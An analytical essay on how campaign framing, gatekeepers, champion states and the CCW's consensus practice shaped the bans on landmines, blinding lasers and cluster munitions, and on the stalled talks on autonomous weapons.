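# How civil society framing shaped which AI risks reached diplomatic agendas

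## How does a risk get onto a diplomatic agenda?

A diplomatic agenda is the set of issues that governments have formally agreed to discuss or negotiate. Most dangers never reach one. Diplomats have limited time, so somebody has to press the case for each new item, and since the 1990s that has often been a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Such coalitions campaigned against anti-personnel landmines, cluster munitions (bombs or shells that scatter many smaller bomblets) and autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Red Cross and a few governments led a quieter effort against lasers that blind soldiers. In 2023 scientists and company heads signed open letters about the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

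These efforts had very different results. Many states have banned landmines, blinding lasers and cluster munitions by treaty. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty.

### Framing

Framing means presenting an issue so that some features stand out and a particular remedy seems to follow. For example, an army officer can describe a landmine as a cheap border defence that slows an invader and frees soldiers for other work. A surgeon can describe the same mine as a device that takes off a farmer's leg, perhaps years after the war has ended. Neither description is false, but they suggest different remedies. If the mine is a defence, the problem is careless use, and the remedy is fences, maps and mines that switch themselves off. If it is something that maims farmers, careful use hardly helps, and the remedy is a ban.

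Governments have written both answers into law. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, a 1996 rule forbids mines outside fenced, monitored and marked areas unless they destroy or deactivate themselves. A separate treaty, signed the following year, forbids all anti-personnel mines.

Campaigners often help get a risk onto the agenda by choosing what to call it. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, write that campaigners call attention to issues, or even create them, by naming and dramatising them. For example, opponents of genital cutting in girls made little progress while the practice was called "female circumcision", which likened it to the familiar circumcision of boys.

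A new frame also has to displace an old one. Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker behind the Red Cross, argued that armies should treat captured medics as neutral, against commanders who regarded them as spoils of war. Campaigners can get round this problem by grafting, which means attaching the new demand to a rule or taboo that people already accept. Richard Price, a political scientist whose work Finnemore and Sikkink draw on, argues that the link with poison, which was already illegal in war, helped to sustain the prohibition on chemical weapons. A successful campaign ends in stigmatisation, which makes a weapon so disreputable that using it is politically damaging.

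### The people and governments involved

Campaigners usually start the process. As Finnemore and Sikkink point out, they can seldom coerce a strong government, so they have to persuade it. Their networks provide information and access to the press and officials. Much then depends on gatekeepers, leading organisations such as Human Rights Watch or the Red Cross. When they adopt an issue, others join in. The political scientist Charli Carpenter argues on the blog Duck of Minerva that causes without such backing seldom become prominent.

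A campaign looks for a champion state, a government willing to lead a treaty effort and to host or fund the talks. Middle-sized countries such as Canada and Norway have filled this role. The major military powers, above all the United States, Russia and China, own or are building many of the weapons at issue. A rule without them covers less of the danger, but they also have the most to give up.

### How a norm spreads

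The standard scholarly account of this comes from the same article by Finnemore and Sikkink. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as what a respectable state does or does not do. Norms in their account have a life cycle, which starts with an emergence stage in which campaigners try to win over some early governments. If enough of these adopt the norm, it passes a tipping point and a "cascade" begins. Governments then join because others have, since they want legitimacy, they want to conform, and their leaders want to be well thought of. In the final stage, states internalise the norm and stop arguing about it, as with the immunity of medical staff in war. Many norms never get past the first stage.

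Women's suffrage is their best-documented case. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to adopt it, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including countries without such pressure.

Twenty states were then about a third of the total. From this and other studies, Finnemore and Sikkink propose that tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted a norm. They find the same share with landmines, where about sixty states supported a ban by May 1997 and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. The United Nations now has 193 members, so a third would be about sixty-five.

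The one-third figure probably deserves less weight than it usually gets. Finnemore and Sikkink offer it as a tentative hypothesis, and they say that nobody had yet explained why norms tip or how to predict when. Scholars have also identified the threshold after the fact. In the landmine case, the rush of signatures came at a signing conference with a fixed date, which might explain the timing as well as a tipping point does.

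The count also doesn't show which states support the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states are "critical", meaning that the norm's purpose suffers without them. France and Britain, which made mines, were critical to a mine ban, unlike countries that neither made nor used them. Sixty-five states with no autonomous weapons programme would be enough by number, but they would include almost none of the governments whose conduct the rule is meant to change. Still, a norm can spread without every critical state, as the mine ban did after the United States refused to join the treaty.

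Some scholars think the content of a demand decides its chances. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued in 1998 that two kinds of demand work best across cultures: protecting vulnerable or "innocent" people from bodily harm, especially when the chain from cause to effect is short, and legal equality of opportunity. This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while the temperance movement, which many of the same people organised, did not. Temperance campaigners also pointed to innocent victims, such as beaten wives and hungry children, but perhaps the causal chain from drinking to harm was too long. Price disagrees. He argues that horror alone cannot explain why some weapons are singled out, because chemical weapons are no more terrible than many that remain legal. If Keck and Sikkink are right, landmines are a nearly ideal subject for a campaign,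 while future AI systems and weapons that have not yet hurt anyone are poor ones.

### The CCW and its consensus practice

The most important treaty forum for weapons of this kind is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 and whose parties meet in Geneva. The convention itself is a framework of general provisions that bans almost nothing. The specific rules are in its five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

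Under Article 8 of the convention, any party may propose a further protocol, so a new protocol is an obvious goal for a campaign against a new weapon. UNODA counted 126 parties in July 2023, of which 119 had accepted the protocol on undetectable fragments but only 97 the one on leftover explosives. The convention had 128 parties by November 2026, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

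The parties hold a review conference about every five years. Between conferences, they can refer a subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, which in practice is a meeting of government delegations. One such group has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017.

All of these bodies decide by consensus, which is not the same as unanimity. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that consensus exists when no state formally objects, and that a state can join it while putting serious reservations on record. Any state can therefore stop a decision by objecting.

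No written rule of the CCW plainly requires consensus. Rule 34 of the CCW's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refers decisions to Article 8 of the convention, which requires states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as they adopted the convention. They adopted the convention without a vote because, according to Rosert's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), the delegates of 1980 could not agree on how to vote. The UN's legal office advised in 1995 that this failure to agree set no rule for the future. By then consensus was a strong habit, and the president of the second review conference affirmed in the CCW's *Final Document* (2001) that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and had taken no decision by vote.

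Rosert wants the parties to keep aiming for consensus but allow a two-thirds vote when it fails. She treats this change as a procedural matter for which a majority of the parties would form a quorum. That reasoning looks shaky because a quorum is the number of delegations that must be present, not the number that must agree. The 2006 draft rules allow amendment by "a decision of the Conference" without specifying a majority, so a government that opposed the reform could insist that this decision also needs consensus.

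The arguments for the practice are that it keeps militarily significant states in the negotiations and that a state is more likely to keep a rule it has accepted. Rosert agrees about compliance and adds that opponents who have to keep listening to the case for a ban sometimes change their position. But Ebo and Prizeman observe that several governments can hide behind the one delegation that objects, which makes opposition look more isolated than it is.

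Campaigners have limited access to the talks. Under the CCW draft rules of 2006, they may attend public meetings, submit papers, and speak in plenary if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves. Working groups generally meet in private.

### Negotiating outside the CCW

When governments grow frustrated with a forum that requires consensus, a state championing the issue can invite willing countries to a separate conference. The Ottawa process on landmines and the Oslo process on cluster munitions both worked this way, and both allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed.

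Supporters can also take a text to the UN General Assembly, where states vote. Ebo and Prizeman give the Arms Trade Treaty as an example. In March 2013 North Korea, Iran and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

The drawback of an outside treaty is that it binds only the states that join it. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-weapon state had taken part in the talks. Outside treaties can still attract many states. According to a table Rosert compiled in January 2021, the landmine ban had 164 parties, more than any CCW protocol, and the cluster munitions ban had 110.

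### Five steps of progress

"Getting onto the agenda" can mean anything from a newspaper headline to a treaty in force. The scale below separates the stages.

| Step | What has to happen | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | The press, the public and leading organisations take up the danger | Editors and gatekeepers, by ignoring it |
| Formal discussion | Governments put the subject on the programme of an official meeting | Governments, though few have much reason to |
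| Negotiating mandate | Governments instruct a body to negotiate an agreement | In a consensus forum, any one state |
| Adopted text | Governments approve the final wording | In a consensus forum, any one state |
| Adherence by states | Governments sign, ratify and comply | Each government, for itself |

An issue can skip the step of getting a negotiating mandate. A summit host may circulate a declaration without one, and governments may sign it because it does not bind them.

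A campaign can win public attention and formal discussion and then get no further, because its opponents have more to lose from a negotiating mandate than from a discussion. A government that wants no new rule loses little by attending a discussion. It appears responsible, hears what others are planning and can argue that existing law is enough. Ebo and Prizeman note that states sceptical of new rules have taken part in the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons. By accepting a negotiating mandate, however, a government concedes that there should be an agreement and allows work on one to begin. Public pressure is also weaker at this stage. A vivid frame can make it embarrassing to refuse to talk about a weapon, but few voters will ever hear that their government objected to the wording of a mandate.

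In Geneva in 2023, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told their expert group on autonomous weapons to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). They left open whether the instrument would be binding. Campaigners could not follow the discussions on that mandate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, published by a women's peace organisation.

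At the November 2026 review conference, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The states settled on "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which falls short of a negotiating mandate and leaves the instrument's content and legal status unclear. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes the result to both American and Russian opposition. At the previous review conference, in 2021, a few countries also prevented progress on incendiary and autonomous weapons, according to *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Human Rights Watch campaigns for rules on both kinds of weapon, but its description of the consensus rule matches that of the UN officials.

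### Proving that a frame moved governments

It is much easier to show that a campaign used a frame than to show that the frame changed what governments did, because nobody can observe a government's motives directly. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that evidence for norms is always indirect, and suggest looking at how governments justify themselves. They argue that when the United States explained why it had to keep using mines in Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. That is a fair inference about the norm, but it does not show that the campaign's frame had any effect. American officials might have felt the same need to explain themselves if the pressure had come from allies, or from their own generals' doubts about the usefulness of mines.

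The effect of framing is hard to isolate because a campaign with a good message often also has the backing of a gatekeeper and a champion state, and targets a weapon that armies can do without. Carpenter wrote on Duck of Minerva that many factors affect which causes advocates take up, in combinations that vary from case to case. If campaigners prefer causes that look winnable, their frames will also seem more powerful than they are. Failures are harder to study because causes that no large organisation adopted leave few records.

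Comparing campaigns helps somewhat in judging the effect of framing, particularly when similar frames had different results or when one issue moved between forums with different voting rules. Dated records also help if they show whether officials adopted a campaign's terms before or after their governments changed position. Survey experiments can isolate the effect of the frame by showing randomly chosen people different descriptions of the same weapon. But the respondents are usually members of the public, and what changes their answers may have little effect on a delegate under instructions from a defence ministry.

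## How did landmines and blinding lasers come to be banned?

The CCW's first review conference opened in Vienna in September 1995, mainly to tighten the convention's rules on landmines and consider a new protocol on laser weapons. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, delegates completed only the work on lasers. In three weeks they banned a weapon that hardly anyone had used, but the talks on landmines, the reason for holding the conference, broke down. Delegates resumed those talks in Geneva and in May 1996 agreed on rules so weak that a group of governments wrote their own treaty outside the CCW.

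### Recasting the landmine

For most of the twentieth century, armies treated anti-personnel mines as ordinary equipment. According to *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020), campaigners faced a weapon that was legal and had no particularly bad reputation, and that officers considered defensive, efficient and indispensable. Critics had called mines barbarous and cowardly when they first appeared in the nineteenth century, but that objection had faded. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tried to restrict them after the Second World War but got only the weak mines protocol of 1980.

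The push to ban landmines came from people who had seen the injuries. It began with public appeals and reports from three small organisations with field experience: Physicians for Human Rights, Asia Watch, and the Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children. In 1992 Human Rights Watch helped found the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), bringing money, professional methods and access to officials. The campaign grew to more than a thousand organisations. The Red Cross, which normally works discreetly, joined a public advocacy campaign for the first time in its history.

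Richard Price analysed the campaign's methods in a 1998 article that Rosert and Sauer draw on heavily. Records from field hospitals showed for the first time how many people mines were injuring and in how many countries. Photographs of amputees then put faces and stories to the figures, and disrupted a military discussion of mines that had been dry and technical.

Campaigners also described economic damage. Clearing mines was expensive, farmers could not work contaminated land, and families and clinics had to care for survivors who could no longer earn a living. Other studies contradicted the officers' argument, finding that mines had little offensive value and hardly affected the outcome of wars. After the Cold War, diplomats were beginning to talk about the security of individuals as well as states, and a weapon that protected a border while maiming the people who lived beside it was hard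 to reconcile with that idea.

Campaigners' boldest comparison was with weapons of mass destruction. They argued that mines, like nuclear or chemical weapons, threatened large numbers of people, killed indiscriminately and tended to escape the control of whoever used them. This exaggerated the scale of the harm, since a mine usually injures one or two people. But the grafting was effective because governments already accepted that some weapons should never be used, however carefully an army handles them. If mines belonged in that class, governments could not defend them by replying that responsible armies map their minefields.

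Some of the best-remembered images of the campaign against landmines appeared after Canada had invited governments to sign a ban. Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in January 1997, and the Broken Chair, a giant wooden chair with a shattered leg, went up outside the United Nations in Geneva that August. Neither can explain how mines reached the diplomatic agenda, but they may have made it harder for governments to stay away from the signing.

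### From the CCW to Ottawa

France asked for a CCW review conference in February 1993, and 29 parties repeated the request in December. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) attributes these requests to the outcry over mines from non-governmental organisations and some political leaders. So the campaign took about three years to bring mines from public attention to a negotiation.

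The negotiation suited the major powers better than the campaigners. Non-governmental organisations could address the preparatory meetings, but they could attend sessions of the conference itself only as members of a government's delegation. The ICBL worked from outside, publishing lists that praised governments in favour of a ban and shamed those against it. Belgium had already passed the first national ban, and the United States had stopped exporting mines.

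The rules of May 1996 still let armies use mines that switch themselves off. Such mines are a solution if the problem is that mines stay dangerous after a war ends. The delegates had accepted much of the campaigners' description of the harm, but not the complete ban they wanted.

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, held a strategy conference in Ottawa with 50 states and 24 observers. At the end he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. Unlike the CCW, the talks that followed, known as the Ottawa process, gave full voting rights only to states that explicitly supported a ban. Everyone else could only observe. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States attended, still hoping for exceptions, and tried to weaken the text.

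On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, also known as the Ottawa Treaty. Members may never use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten. They may not attach reservations to the treaty. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

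The Nobel committee had awarded the 1997 peace prize to the ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, two months before the signing, and credited them with much of the result. In *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, a speech published by Santa Clara University, Williams argued more broadly that small and middle powers can work with civil society and need not treat it as an adversary. She was hardly a neutral judge, but the sequence of events supports part of what she said. Governments saw the same photographs and hospital figures in both forums, but agreed on a timer in one and a ban in the other. The imagery seems to have persuaded many governments but not the few that could block consensus, and it took a change of forum to turn that support into a treaty.

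### Lasers and a familiar injury

The Swedish government first proposed a ban on laser weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, a trade-press account. Diplomats in the 1970s classed lasers as "future weapons", which made them seem less pressing than napalm, whose injuries were already familiar. Sweden tried again in 1986, with Switzerland, at an international Red Cross conference where governments also vote. A few states with an interest in such weapons objected, and Doswald-Beck writes that most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons.

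The Red Cross started to read the specialist literature, concluded that armies really were developing lasers to blind people, and held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991:

- The opening meeting asked whether anyone was likely to build the weapons in quantity and whether they would usually blind.
- The next examined the technology and the medical effects.
- A third compared blindness with other battle injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.
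- The last considered the law. Participants disagreed about whether blinding lasers were already illegal, but most wanted a specific rule and thought a CCW protocol was the best place for it.

A ban on blinding lasers faced an obstacle that the landmine campaign did not. A laser hits what the soldier aims at, so nobody could call it indiscriminate, and it does not kill. The legal argument therefore had to rest on the rule against unnecessary suffering, which protects soldiers. Doswald-Beck found that many officials readily accepted limits on harm to civilians but had difficulty with the idea of limits on what an army could do to enemy soldiers in battle. Human Rights Watch reported in 1995 that American military lawyers had concluded that deliberate blinding was lawful.

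The Red Cross focused its case against laser weapons on an injury that people could imagine. Its eight-page brochure of September 1994, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, had a photograph of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on its cover. The photograph linked a new weapon to a familiar injury and to the disgrace of chemical weapons. The text explained that no protection was possible and described the severe depression that follows sudden loss of sight. A separate question-and-answer paper disputed the claim that blinding is kinder than killing.

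The campaign against blinding lasers was still fairly quiet. Red Cross delegates visited ministries, national Red Cross societies contacted politicians, and medical, veterans' and blind people's associations gave their public support. The proposed laser ban also advanced alongside the effort against landmines. In June 1995 the European Parliament and the Organisation of African Unity both endorsed a laser protocol in resolutions that were mainly about mines. Sweden had used the same opportunity earlier, pressing until the documents that called the review conference allowed for a new protocol. Most governments had been reluctant because they did not want to draw attention away from mines.

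In spring 1995, the objection that blinding lasers were science fiction stopped being credible. The Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring an enemy's eyes among its main uses. The US army was about to buy a laser mounted on an M16 rifle that could blind permanently at up to a kilometre. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the ban, because ministries that had thought such weapons were far in the future could now see them for sale.

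At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States still opposed one outright. Under the consensus rule, its objection would probably have been enough to block it. In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes, which led to a high-level review in the Pentagon. Senator Patrick Leahy and two congressmen, Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums, had already written to the administration, and in July 51 members of Congress signed a similar letter. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the United States would prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind permanently and would support negotiations.

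Doswald-Beck gives much of the credit for the American reversal to Human Rights Watch and Congress, although she was deputy head of the Red Cross legal division and might have been expected to favour her own organisation's role. The dates fit her account, but the Pentagon may have had reasons that no outsider saw. The reversal also came with concessions in the treaty text.

### How the laser ban became narrower

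The conference gave lasers four half-day sessions. The wording had started out much broader than it ended up.

| Issue | Red Cross proposal | Chairman's draft, January 1995 | Protocol of October 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding as a method of warfare | Forbidden | Forbidden with laser beams | Not forbidden in general terms; states must take feasible precautions to avoid it |
| Lasers covered | Any laser weapon used against eyesight | Those "primarily designed to blind" | Those specifically designed to blind permanently |
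| Accidental blinding | No exception | Exempt | Exempt, including when the target is optical equipment |
| Production | Not mentioned | Forbidden, in brackets | Allowed |
| Transfer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Forbidden |

The American wording shaped the definition of the weapon. Perry's statement had used the phrase "specifically designed", which delegations immediately read in different ways. France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser that could also do something else. The Americans said it also covered weapons with blinding as only one of their functions. The Red Cross pressed for the American reading to be written into the text, and the conference agreed. According to the ICRC's legal casebook, the protocol bans a laser if permanent blinding is its sole combat function or one of several. The ban protects the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact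 lenses.

The hardest dispute was about soldiers who might turn ordinary military lasers on people's eyes. Armies already used these lasers to measure distances and mark targets. Britain and the United States feared that a direct prohibition would expose their own troops to war-crimes charges over accidents. Germany replied that the conference should worry about the victims of blinding rather than possible defendants. A few states worked out a compromise in private and presented it as the only one possible. It requires governments to train their forces and take other practical measures to avoid blinding people.

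The exemption for optical equipment is probably the ban's weakest point. A laser aimed at a pair of binoculars leaves the binoculars unharmed and blinds the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call the blinding incidental, so the exemption cannot cover it, but the text does not settle the matter. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Austria did win a ban on transfer by pointing out that a member could otherwise sell the weapon to a state that had not joined.

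According to Doswald-Beck, most states would have accepted a broader rule against using lasers to blind. They settled for the narrower one because the conference needed consensus. The narrower rule still had some effect, as the American army cancelled the rifle-mounted laser that October.

The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998. In a statement reprinted in Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the Red Cross called it the first ban since 1868, when states outlawed exploding bullets, to come before a weapon's use in battle. "Before wide use" is safer, because the Red Cross had itself publicised a possible case of earlier use during the Vienna conference. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that the case involved an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War, who was looking through a rangefinder when a flash from an Iraqi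 bunker blinded him. The Red Cross described him as one of the first known victims of the new weapon. Either the flash came from some other kind of laser or the weapon had already had a little use.

### Were the landmine figures right?

Almost nobody had been hurt by a blinding laser, so the Red Cross had to rely on medical predictions of the harm. Landmine campaigners could point to actual victims, whose numbers can be checked.

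The Nobel committee wrote in 1997 that probably more than a hundred million anti-personnel mines lay across several continents. No later total replaces that estimate, because monitoring since then has mostly measured contaminated land rather than counted mines. But clearance records make the estimate look too high. In 2025, deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). At that pace, clearing a hundred million mines would take almost nine hundred years. Yet the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, and 32 members of the treaty have finished clearing every minefield they knew of. The remaining countries may hold a very large share of the mines, but a much smaller original total seems likelier. The negotiators can hardly have taken the figure literally either,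 since they gave states ten years to clear their land.

The casualty estimates have a similar problem. Campaigners in the 1990s commonly said that mines killed or injured about 26,000 people a year. According to Common Dreams' report on the 2025 edition, the ICBL's annual *Landmine Monitor* has recorded 165,724 casualties since 1999, or roughly 6,400 a year, a quarter of the earlier figure.

The campaign's figure was an estimate of all casualties, while the Monitor counts only recorded ones, and many deaths in remote war zones go unrecorded. The Monitor's count also starts after some heavily mined wars had ended and clearance had begun. However, it includes victims of unexploded shells and other debris as well as mines, which raises the total. So the campaign's figure was probably too high, but the Monitor's count isn't enough to tell by how much.

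Rosert and Sauer, citing a 1998 article by De Larrinaga and Sjolander, write that campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims despite data to the contrary. This is central to the legal case because campaigners argued that mines broke the rule that weapons must distinguish between soldiers and civilians. If most of the injured were soldiers, mines might still be cruel, but the charge that they were indiscriminate would be weaker.

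Later data support the campaigners' case. Civilians made up 90 per cent of the casualties recorded in 2024, according to UN News (2025), and at least 84 per cent in 2025. Children make up 36 per cent of the civilian victims since 1999 whose age is known, according to the Associated Press report *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

The later counts do not fully answer the objection, which concerned data from the 1990s, because they come from a period when most armies had given up mines. Armies at war also seldom publish their own losses to mines, so the records probably miss many soldiers. During a battle, a soldier advancing through a minefield runs a greater risk than a farmer who has fled. The farmer's risk begins when he comes home and may last for decades. The campaign's picture of mines is accurate for those decades but less so for the war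 itself.

I think the imagery did little harm to the negotiation on either count, because the treaty's rules did not depend on the totals. A mine can tear off a child's leg whether there are a hundred million others or twenty million.

### The treaty's effects

Global Rift reports that Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition counts 94 countries that have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. This is the treaty's most solid result, because states declare what they destroy and destroyed mines can't injure anyone. Croatia declared its territory clear of mines in March 2026.

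The treaty also seems to have influenced governments that refused to sign. The United States used anti-personnel mines only once after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002, and stopped producing them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. It was also the largest funder of mine clearance, which makes it harder to credit the treaty alone for the cleared land but is what one would expect if stigmatisation had worked. But the United States sent Ukraine mines of the type the treaty bans in 2024, and Russia and Myanmar, also outside the treaty, have used mines extensively, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025).

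Casualties have been rising again. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The Associated Press attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria.

### The European withdrawals

In 2025 five members of the treaty, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a country gives notice. Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) gives the dates of the five notices.

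| State | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The treaty still had 162 members in December 2026. None of the five had joined at the start. Delval and Rogers (2025) note in *Legality and Reality* that the three Baltic states joined between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland only in 2012. They began to reconsider after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

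All five gave the worsening security situation as their reason. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), a study from Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, found several causes for Finland's decision, including Finland's demographic and economic conditions and political shifts in Finland and the United States. It found that the most important was a new assessment of how Russia fights, based on the war in Ukraine. In the 1990s the campaign had argued partly that mines were of little military use, which was easy to accept for a country that expected no invasion. By 2025 that military argument had changed, although the harm shown in the photographs of amputees had not.

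Ukraine cannot leave the treaty while the fighting lasts, because withdrawal does not take effect for a state that is at war when its six-month notice period ends. It has instead declared the treaty "suspended". Landmine Monitor calls this unlawful, and Canada and the UN also say the treaty does not allow it. The Ukrainian foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines gives the aggressor an asymmetric advantage. Almost a quarter of Ukraine's territory may now be contaminated, which makes it the clearest example of what the campaigners warned about.

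The withdrawals cannot explain the casualties of 2025, because the earliest took effect only in the last days of that year. Their effects will depend on what the five governments do next, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Finnish armed forces were planning to buy a million anti-personnel mines for about €100 million, with delivery due by 2028. The British charity Action on Armed Violence objects that the purchase endangers civilians and weakens humanitarian law (Overton, 2026, *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*). Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, had shortly before called Russia a long-term threat to his country and to Europe.

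## How did the cluster munitions campaign win its treaty?

The 1997 landmine ban did not cover cluster munitions, which maim people in much the same way. Many of the bomblets they scatter do not explode on landing, and a farmer who hits one with a hoe can set it off long afterwards. American aircraft dropped about 270 million bomblets on Laos between 1964 and 1973, and roughly 30 per cent failed to explode, according to Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026).

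### The landmine comparison

Campaigners called unexploded bomblets "de facto landmines", a phrase the political scientist Margarita Petrova discusses in a 2018 article. This was a form of grafting, in which campaigners tie a new rule to one that is already accepted. Most governments had by then promised never to use anti-personnel landmines, which lie on the ground until somebody touches them, so campaigners could ask why they kept another weapon that often ended up doing the same thing.

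The campaign first asked for a moratorium and demanded a ban only later. Human Rights Watch (2025) recalls handing out a memo calling for one at the CCW in December 1999, when it asked only for a moratorium. In November 2003 it joined 84 other groups in founding the Cluster Munition Coalition, whose first demand was that armies stop using the weapons until the humanitarian problems were solved.

The fullest history of what followed is Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009). Borrie worked at the UN's disarmament research institute, attended many of the meetings and wrote the book with Norwegian funding. He sympathizes with the campaign but also reports its internal quarrels.

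The landmine campaign gave the Coalition people as well as a taboo to build on. Most groups active in the Coalition also worked on mines, and in December 2006 the ICBL added cluster munitions to its own mandate. But the Coalition had few national branches, and the press and public often did not see bomblets as a separate problem from mines. Its leaders chose to lobby particular ministers and court the media. According to Borrie, many British organisations had lost faith in mass protest after more than a million people marched in London in February 2003 without stopping the invasion of Iraq. The existing taboo probably made this smaller kind of campaign possible, because officials already knew the argument.

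### Lebanon and the weak mandate of 2006

In July and August 2006 Israel fired cluster munitions into southern Lebanon. They included the M-85, a bomblet designed to destroy itself if it fails to explode on landing. Britain and Norway regarded the M-85 as a model of reliability, so the war tested the strongest case for cluster munitions. Clearance teams found M-85s that had neither exploded nor destroyed themselves.

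At the CCW's review conference that November, Sweden presented a declaration by 25 states calling for a ban on cluster munitions that posed serious humanitarian hazards, for example because they were unreliable or inaccurate. Britain responded with a text it had negotiated with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The text provided for one more meeting of experts, to consider how existing law applied and how the weapons' design affected their reliability. The conference adopted the British text, and Mexico formally dissociated itself from the result.

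Norway had expected this and had a plan. On the second-to-last day its foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced a conference in Oslo to start work on a ban. The head of the American delegation complained that going outside the CCW was unhealthy for the convention. British diplomats, who had put their compromise together in less than five days, were angry too. But the weak mandate helped Norway, which could now argue that the CCW had had its chance. The 25 signatures on the Swedish declaration also gave Norway a first list of governments to invite.

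### The Oslo process

Norway hoped for about 30 governments at the Oslo conference on 22 and 23 February 2007, and 49 came. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Brazil stayed out of the process throughout. Delegates watched a short film by the photographer John Rodsted, who had walked through a Lebanese field filming unexploded M-85s in close-up. At a public forum the day before, Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian army deminer, described losing his hands and feet to an American bomblet in 2000. Survivors had been almost entirely absent from the CCW's talks.

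On the last day, 46 governments committed themselves to conclude a treaty by 2008 banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Japan, Poland and Romania did not join them. Norway's negotiators had deliberately left the phrase undefined, so each government could sign in the hope that its own newer weapons would turn out to be acceptable. Germany wanted a definition added immediately, and Britain had begun to talk about "dumb" cluster munitions, meaning the ones it was willing to give up.

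Conferences followed in Lima, Vienna, Wellington and Dublin. Attendance rose from 49 governments in Oslo to 68 in Lima and 138 in Vienna. Many of the newcomers were developing countries, some with bomblets still in their fields, and they cared more about the injuries than about the weapon's military value. In September 2007 Norway used the tenth anniversary of the mine treaty to recruit more of them. Støre told the guests he saw no reason why the states that had banned mines should not join this effort.

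### Reversing the burden of proof

For years the CCW's experts had discussed which cluster munitions were reliable enough to keep. Critics had to show that a given type did too much harm, its owners could reply with results from test ranges, and the weapon stayed legal while the matter was in doubt.

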